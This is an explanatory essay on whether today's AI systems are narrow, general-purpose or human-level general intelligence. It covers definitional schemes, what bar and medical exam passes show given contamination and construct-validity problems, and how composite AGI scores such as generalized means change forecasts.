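# Are today's AI systems general-purpose? The gap to human-level general intelligence and what it implies for AGI forecasts

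## Narrow, general-purpose and generally intelligent: three different claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks. Several companies have made it their stated goal. For most of the field's history, it was easy to tell that AGI had not arrived, because each working program did only one thing, such as playing chess, reading handwriting or turning speech into text. The leading systems of 2026 write software, build financial reports, read charts and pass professional exams, all without being rebuilt for each job.

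Whether this makes them "general" depends on what the word means. It may mean only that a system is not narrow, which requires abilities that extend beyond one task or a small family of tasks. It may mean that the system is general-purpose, which requires a single system to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Or it may mean human-level general intelligence, which is AGI. Each claim is stronger than the last. A program that attempts everything but does it all badly is neither narrow nor general-purpose, and a general-purpose system can still fall well short of a person. Much of the disagreement over how close AGI is comes from people treating proof of one of these claims as proof of another.

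### A chess engine and a language model

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, illustrates how a narrow system works. Its neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses both to decide which continuations to examine. Training starts from random play. The program plays itself repeatedly, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the estimates fit the results better. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero, given no knowledge of the games except their rules, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each.

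The word "general" in that title fairly describes the algorithm, which worked for three games, but not the networks it produced. Each game needed its own trained network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

A large language model is also a neural network, but its developers train it on very different material. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text on any subject and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Predicting the next line of a proof, a contract or a computer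 program requires some knowledge of each, so this one simple objective produces a range of abilities that nobody specified individually.

Pre-training alone produces a system that continues text. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaZero learned in the same way, but its only scores were the results of board games. The graded tasks for a language model include writing code and operating a computer.

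The model is only the trained network, which takes in text and images and returns text. To get work done, developers place it inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, its tools and repeated calls to it. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished. A model that uses tools in this way to take a series of actions toward a goal is an agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes the current version of the company's strongest public model running loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinating hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

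People disagree about how much of a system's ability comes from the network and how much from the harness. In the opinion of one speaker at the World Science Festival, most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the harness, which the speaker called classical, symbolic AI, built from loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. The speaker was arguing against the idea that scale alone would produce AGI. Given this disagreement, a rating of "the AI" should specify whether it covers the bare model or the model with its tools.

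Chess illustrates the contrast between the two kinds of system, because language models can play it too. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave them Elo ratings, which are computed from results against rated opponents, on a scale tied to the website chess.com. The average user there was rated about 611, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, 2839. Only one language model in that comparison, OpenAI's o3 at its low setting, rated above the average user. Stronger models existed by February 2026. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten leading models play one another, and their ratings ranged from 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 773 and below for the weakest, on an internal scale that does not convert into human ratings. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The results illustrate that a system's skill at chess does not show how general it is, since these language models are mediocre players but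 less narrow than AlphaZero, which mastered the game.

### Where the terms come from

The futurist Ray Kurzweil originally used "narrow AI" in contrast to "strong AI", according to *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a first-hand account by Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term "AGI". A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them.

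"General-purpose AI" has a legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, such a model must show "significant generality", be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be one that other developers can integrate into a variety of systems and applications. The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI *system* as a product based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes.

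This definition doesn't compare the model with a person, and in practice the threshold is low. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computation typically trains a model of about a billion parameters. The Act presumes the most advanced capabilities only at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as much. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that a model limited to transcribing speech or sharpening images doesn't qualify as general-purpose however much computation went into it, while a smaller model can qualify if it is broad enough.

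"AGI" is the least settled of the three labels. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. They later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on how to rate progress towards AGI, reproduces Gubrud's definition, which required systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Legg and Goertzel defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, without mentioning the brain or military uses.

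Even Goertzel had doubts about the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others. The same is true of people, which is why the usual definitions require the range of tasks humans can do, not every possible task.

### Breadth and level

The Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" separates generality from performance, which the word "general" blurs together. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. A system is narrow if it does so on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it does so on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is measured against people. From the second level upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared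 only with that of fluent, literate writers. To earn a level in the general category, a system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, though it may score higher on some.

| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | | ChatGPT, as rated in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026): in dispute |
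| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | | |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | |

Stockfish, a chess engine, is at the bottom of the narrow column with AlphaZero because no human can beat it. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is there because it does this better than the world's best scientists. Morris and colleagues put the language models of September 2023 at level 1 overall because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The paper's table lists ChatGPT rather than a particular model, and The Decoder took the rating to apply to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

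Claude Fable 5.2 clearly belongs in the general column, but its row is harder to determine. Anthropic reports scores of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, 74.2% on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. These scores are shares of tasks or points and can't be converted into percentiles of people. The scheme's inventors also proposed no list of tasks and no pass mark, though they expected the mark to be very high and probably below 100%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which takes level 2 as the threshold for AGI, described the models of June 2026 as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. A reader who gives more weight to coding and mathematics than to freelance projects could reasonably put the December models a row higher.

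The names of the levels have caused some confusion. "Emerging AGI" describes a system that does most things about as well as an unskilled person, which is not AGI in the sense of matching people across most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier uses of the term "AGI". Describing ChatGPT as "a level 1 AGI" in 2023 therefore does not mean that AGI in that sense arrived that year.

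A more serious complaint is that the DeepMind scheme treats generality as binary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025). Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grades generality in steps and reserves one of the upper steps for agents that can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. The objection is fair, because a binary scale puts a 2023 chatbot and a 2026 agent that runs for days in the same category. All the progress between them then has to be counted as better performance, although a good part of it consists of tasks the chatbot could not attempt at all.

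### Two ways of being broad

A system can handle a wide range of tasks for either of two reasons. It may have trained on something like each task (breadth by coverage), or it may be able to work out tasks it never trained for (breadth by adaptation). A clerk who has filled in every form in the office has coverage, while one who can handle a new form has adaptation. Most people have a good deal of both.

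Developers openly aim for broad coverage in their training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra says the corpus aims at "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". Where examples of some domain, language or kind of task are scarce, the company uses specialised models to generate more. It also worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work. A good result on knowledge work therefore partly reflects training on similar tasks. The model's work is still just as useful, but the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform in an occupation for which nobody made examples.

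Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills essential to generality because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. They cite the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who built the same idea into his definition of AGI as AI that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. On this view, covering many tasks does not make a system general if it cannot learn new ones. The counterargument is that if companies can cover nine tenths of paid work by gathering and generating examples of it, a system that adapts poorly could still meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". How much work can be covered this way is one of the main disagreements between people who expect AGI soon and people who do not, and how much it matters to a forecast depends on the definition of AGI the forecaster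 adopts.

The two are difficult to tell apart from the outside. With more than ten trillion tokens in the training set, a problem that looks new to the examiner may be very similar to one in the data, and similarity is a matter of degree. Testers therefore try to put models in unfamiliar situations. *Game Arena* reports that the language models all favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence, and adds a version of the test to see how they adapt in the early game.

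Still, a language model can play an invented card game, perhaps poorly, from a one-paragraph description, with no change to its parameters. AlphaZero has no way to take in such a description.

### Why "narrow" no longer fits

By the definition above, today's leading models are not narrow. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on software engineering, mathematics, legal work, healthcare and bioinformatics, in many languages. Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark. A user switches the model from one task to another by typing a different request. The leading models also count as general-purpose under European law. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and Anthropic Ireland describes itself as the provider of the company's general-purpose AI models in Europe.

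People can pose almost any intellectual problem in text, and a system that answers a legal question, repairs a program and plans an experiment has done three tasks, even if it produced each answer one token at a time. One of the two usual arguments for still calling such a system narrow is that it performs a single task, predicting text, and is therefore as narrow as a chess engine. This confuses the training objective with the task. Training also no longer consists only of pre-training, since reinforcement learning rewards finished work rather than likely continuations.

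A single system that performs thousands of distinct tasks competently is general-purpose, however it acquired those skills. Some people describe the model as a bundle of narrow skills, each learned from its own examples. This is the coverage point again, and it may be partly right as an explanation of how the system became broad. The people who make this argument would do better to say that the system adapts poorly, which is what they mean.

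None of this shows that the models are AGI. AGI is defined against a human standard and "general-purpose" is not, so a system can be general-purpose and still fall far short of AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes two levels of general-purpose AI below "full" AGI. Systems at the first perform at an average human level, and systems at the second perform most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. It reserves "full" AGI for systems that learn efficiently and do roughly all human intellectual work on their own, at expert level or above. Because a system can be neither narrow nor AGI, ruling out one does not establish the other.

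Definitions of AGI also conflict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. It did not hold under the Levels scheme, a definition drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, or the computer scientist François Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at novel tasks. Economic definitions gave no result without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so the particular results may be out of date, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The definitions measure different things, so they would still give conflicting results for newer models unless those models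 satisfied all five families.

### Moving the line in either direction

Once a machine can do a task, people stop counting the task as evidence of intelligence. This is known as the AI effect. Chess had long been considered a mark of intelligence, but when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics responded that it had won by brute force and understood nothing. The same happened to reading printed text and recognising speech, which were once central problems of AI and are now ordinary phone features. A saying known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Anyone who judges by that rule will never conclude that AGI has arrived, whatever machines can do.

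However, the charge of moving the goalposts is not always fair. Deep Blue played chess well without the broad abilities that people had assumed a machine would need, so they were right to stop treating chess as a mark of intelligence. It can also be fair to discount the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing takes it for a human. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, when judges in a controlled study picked it as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. But researchers had known since the 1960s that simple programs can fool people, and Morris and colleagues had already rejected the test for that reason in 2023. Because this objection predates GPT-4.5's success, it carries more weight than one raised afterwards.

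The opposite habit is to lower the definition until an existing system meets it. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because generality is the property that matters. Morris and colleagues answered that generality must be paired with a standard of performance, which a model does not meet if it can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* By September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, was saying he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

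People can have a financial interest in a looser or stricter definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition also determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, which affects company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation. People with a stake in the definition may still be right about the facts. The usual precaution is to specify the tasks, the human comparison group and the pass mark before testing the model. The Levels paper specified the comparison group, skilled adults, but not the tasks or the pass mark.

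## What passing a professional exam shows

People who argue that an AI system has reached human level often point to the professional exams it has passed. They reason that a licensing exam certifies that a person is fit to begin practising a profession, so a system that passes the exam has the ability that the profession needs.

The second step, that AI models can pass the exam, is now hardly in dispute. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading models of 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination, and they answered between 95.6% and 97.2% correctly. The problem is inferring from a pass that a model can do the job. That inference requires a further premise, usually unstated, that the exam measures the same thing in a language model as in a person.

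### Why an exam predicts human competence

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. One part of construct validity is content validity, which requires the tasks to cover every important aspect of the ability. Two other parts are convergent validity, which requires tests of the same ability to give similar results, and discriminant validity, which requires that tests of different abilities do not. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these two the core of the concept as Cronbach and Meehl first formulated it in 1955.

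The most important evidence about a licensing exam is whether people who pass it do the job better. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* cites research that links passing such exams to better outcomes for patients.

When a person passes a professional exam, it indicates wider ability because of how people prepare for it. Someone who passes a medical exam has normally spent years in medical school and examined patients under supervision. They can also hold a conversation, remember yesterday's patient and notice when someone's account is inconsistent. The exam tests little of this, and it doesn't need to, because nearly everyone who passes can do these things. A language model acquires its exam knowledge mainly from text, so passing doesn't guarantee that it has these other abilities.

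A simple statistical model treats a test score as λF + e, where F is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the test reflects it, and e is everything specific to that test, including luck and practice on similar questions. Examiners estimated the relation between score and ability from human candidates. If an AI system's score owes much more to e than a person's does, the same score implies less ability. The relation may hold for AI systems too, but a pass alone can't establish that, so someone has to measure it again for them.

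### The bar exam claim of 2023

The best-known exam result in AI is GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. The company's previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th.

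The organisation that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found no source in OpenAI's report for GPT-4's reported percentile. An early draft by the researchers who had run the simulated exam mentioned an online percentile chart in a footnote. The chart that fits comes from a February sitting in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of candidates.

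| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, took their average (287.6) from official data and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and another 31% score between 270 and GPT-4's 298. Leaving out those who failed, 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%, did worse than GPT-4. (The paper's abstract gives 48th.)

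Claims about human-level performance depend a good deal on the comparison group. In the Levels of AGI scheme, a score at the 90th percentile on this one exam would count as Expert, while a score at the 45th would fall just short of Competent.

Martínez also checked the score itself and replicated the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% correct against 75.7% in the original test. The result varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when GPT-4 was given only the question to 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. The evidence for the essay score is weaker. The original graders were lawyers, but they did not report using a formal rubric or having any training in bar exam grading, and they did not initially grade blind. If their scores were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 48th percentile of July test-takers to the 31st.

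GPT-4 still passed, since its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. The researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But Martínez has the better case on the comparison group, because a sample in which most people have already failed the exam doesn't represent lawyers well. Even the corrected percentiles may overstate how well GPT-4 compares with lawyers, because candidates have little reason to aim above the pass mark.

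### Whether the model has seen the questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. A developer can look for it by searching the training data for short strings of text from each question, then scoring the model again without the questions that match. OpenAI checked for contamination in each benchmark it reported for GPT-4.

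Searching for exact strings misses a question that someone has translated or reworded on a student forum. It also requires access to the training data, which companies rarely give. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how it built GPT-4's dataset, and that nobody could properly evaluate the bar exam result without that information.

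Outsiders can instead use questions written after the model's training ended, or give the model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They can also alter the questions, as *None of the Others* (2025) does by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct one. The right answer no longer shares any wording with what the model may have memorised, so the model has to reject each of the other options. Memory can also mislead the model, because exam writers often include this option but seldom make it the correct one.

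*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) made this change to some licensing and specialist questions. It turned others into open-ended questions, or required the model to find every true statement in a list. The best of the 21 models tested, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 percentage points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. It is not among the strongest models now available. Lasik and colleagues found little evidence of contamination, so memorised questions probably don't explain most of the drop.

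One explanation is that models use clues in the answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 still got 37.7% of image-based medical questions right when the images were withheld. When the testers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score fell to 20%, the level of random guessing, because the familiar wrong options were no longer there to help it guess.

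Another explanation is that the altered questions are harder. Finding every true statement is harder than choosing among five ready-made combinations, even for people, and only a comparison with doctors on the same altered questions would separate the two effects. Not all models rely heavily on the answer options. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with them and 88.9% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

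### From exam questions to patients

Whoever writes a medical exam question has already done part of the doctor's work by picking out the relevant symptoms, leaving out most of what doesn't matter and making sure there is an answer. Several studies have tested models by having them do some of this work themselves.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) presented 29 cases to 21 models one stage at a time. The models did best at the final diagnosis, when they had most of the information, and worst at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should still be considering. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

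That failure rate makes the models look worse than they were, because an answer failed if it left out one correct item or included one wrong item. The models' overall accuracy, measured as the average proportion correct, was between 81% and 90%, and the testers had left optional reasoning settings switched off. The order of difficulty is more reliable than the failure rate. In a statistical analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* found a similar pattern within a single exam on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on the matching questions, but on case descriptions the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician.

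*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* argues that scoring each question separately can also hide how often a model makes at least one mistake in a case. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a five-step case without a mistake only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Patients also leave out details. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good response would ask for the missing details or at least qualify its advice. In a sample of 50 responses, a panel of four AI models judged 24% to be overconfident, while two independent clinicians judged 48% and 30% to be.

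The same models did well on MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, so Afrasyab attributes the failures to poor calibration (confidence that doesn't match the evidence) rather than lack of knowledge. The sample is small, and some of the automatic cuts left a question the model could still answer. But among the 28 responses where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing, Afrasyab and the two clinicians rated half as overconfident by majority vote.

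Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well members of the public could assess medical cases with a model's help. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

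Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

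Some of the loss occurred because participants left out relevant information, as they did at the start of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined in detail. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. More was lost because participants often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model had offered. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

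Exam-style scores did not predict any of this. A model could score above 80% on 236 MedQA questions selected to cover the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Testing with simulated patients, played by another language model, didn't help much. They named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on individual scenarios were a poor guide to how real people would do.

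The people using the models were arguably partly to blame for the failures because they left out important facts. But real patients do this too, and drawing those facts out is part of a doctor's job. The more serious limitation is that all three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better too.

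### Narrowing gaps and imperfect exams

People who take exam results seriously can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that later models keep narrowing the gaps critics find. In *Reasoning-optimised large language models reach near-expert accuracy on board-style orthopaedic exams*, GPT-4 answered 69.7% of 702 questions correctly, and OpenAI's later o3 model answered 93.6% correctly. Rao and colleagues found that newer releases generally beat older ones from the same company. A failure recorded in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

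Still, the orthopaedic result is an improvement on exam questions, the kind of evidence in dispute. Gemini 3 Pro's score without answer options and the gains on Rao's staged cases are stronger evidence, because they show progress on tasks less like the usual exam format.

Faults in the exams can make a model look worse than it is. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examines the 63 of 1,273 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong. Fourteen depended on a figure that the benchmark had left out. Another 12 were ambiguous and had since been corrected in the question banks they came from. Together these account for 41% of o1's apparent errors. However, o1 never pointed out that anything was wrong with these questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so for only a few, whereas a doctor asked to interpret a missing scan would presumably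 ask for it.

Exams are imperfect measures of people, too. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't test the law of any particular US state, and that lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. Licensing bodies normally require a degree as well as an exam, and doctors have to work under supervision before they can practise alone. It is therefore fair to ask for the same kind of evidence about a model by looking at how it performs in supervised use.

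### What a pass does establish

If contamination doesn't explain the score, a pass shows that a system can recall much of a profession's textbook knowledge and apply it to a written problem that supplies the necessary facts. This is an achievement many people did not expect from a program trained to predict text. So when a current model gives bad medical advice, a lack of medical knowledge is often not the main reason. Passes in several unrelated professions also support the claim that a system is general-purpose, since no narrow system could do the same.

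Giving professionals a system that passes their exam may not improve their work. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Failing an exam can be more informative than passing it. A system that fails probably lacks knowledge that the job requires, whereas one that passes may still lack abilities that the exam didn't test. The leading models now seldom fail, and many exams are saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the exam to tell them apart. On the Japanese exam, the differences between the four models were not statistically significant. Measuring the remaining gap between these systems and people requires other tests, such as cognitive test batteries and tasks drawn from paid work.

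## Whether general ability can be summed into one score

A professional exam covers one field, whereas a cognitive test battery samples many abilities, from vocabulary and arithmetic to memory and reaction time. Psychologists combine a person's results into a single score, such as an IQ. Several researchers have tried to do the same for AI, because one number would show at a glance how close a system is to human-level general intelligence. Whether that number is meaningful depends on which abilities it includes and whether it makes sense to add their scores together.

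### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include people who disagree about much else in AI, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models.

They turn this definition into a test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, at least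 implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from the theory and score each out of 10, so a system with full marks gets 100% and counts as AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
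| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, planning, working out unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
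| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

More than half of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Three abilities did not improve, and in one of them, long-term memory storage, both models scored zero. The storage tasks include recalling the gist of a story, carrying out a learned procedure given only its name, and continuing to follow a user's correction without a reminder. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the harness has saved a note. Whether that note counts as memory depends on whether the rating covers the model alone or the model with its tools. Researchers are trying to make models that keep learning after training.

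The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do them. This makes the test harder to train for, but two assessors could reach different totals. GPT-5's 57% score came from testing in "Auto" mode, in which the product decides how long the model reasons, so it may not be the best GPT-5 could do. The model dates from August 2025, so its profile can't represent the models of December 2026.

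Hendrycks and colleagues' score leaves out specialised professional know-how, and they say it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

### When one ability is missing altogether

An ordinary average allows strength in one ability to make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this can hide the fact that a system completely lacks an essential ability. The 10-point maximum for each ability limits the problem, since proving open theorems earns no more points than being good at calculus. But a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would still score 90%, which makes it sound nearly complete even though it would need to be told everything again each day.

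Fourati's alternative is the generalized mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, each from 0 to 100, and the exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

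On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. For p = 0.5, the average of their square roots is 7.005, and squaring that gives 49. The table below repeats the calculation for other exponents and for two imaginary versions of GPT-5 that differ only in their memory storage score. Fourati uses the version that scores 30 to illustrate what a successor might gain.

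| Exponent | Memory storage 0 (actual) | Memory storage 1 | Memory storage 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 50 | 57 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 9 | 49 |

The ordinary average barely changes when a system goes from storing no memories to storing them poorly. The geometric mean changes too much, jumping from 0 to 39 when the memory storage score rises from 0 to 1 out of 100. With strict averages like this one, the result depends mostly on whether an assessor scored the weakest ability as zero or almost zero.

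Fourati's own figure for GPT-5 at p = 0 is 16, calculated from a slightly different profile that averages 58%. It isn't zero because the paper's formula replaces every zero with 0.000001. With the same constant, the 57% profile gives about 10 if the scores run from 0 to 100 and about 15 if they run from 0 to 1, although a measure of ability should not change with the units.

To avoid choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. As support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason why an average over ten abilities should equal the share of puzzles a model solves.

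The objection itself is still sound. The choice of average matters because ability is uneven, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. If a system had the same score in every ability, every exponent would give the same result. All the averages therefore reach 100% at the same time, and differ only in how far away they place a system before then. That difference would matter a great deal to someone extending a trend line, because between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the ordinary average more than doubled while the geometric mean, without the constant, stayed at zero.

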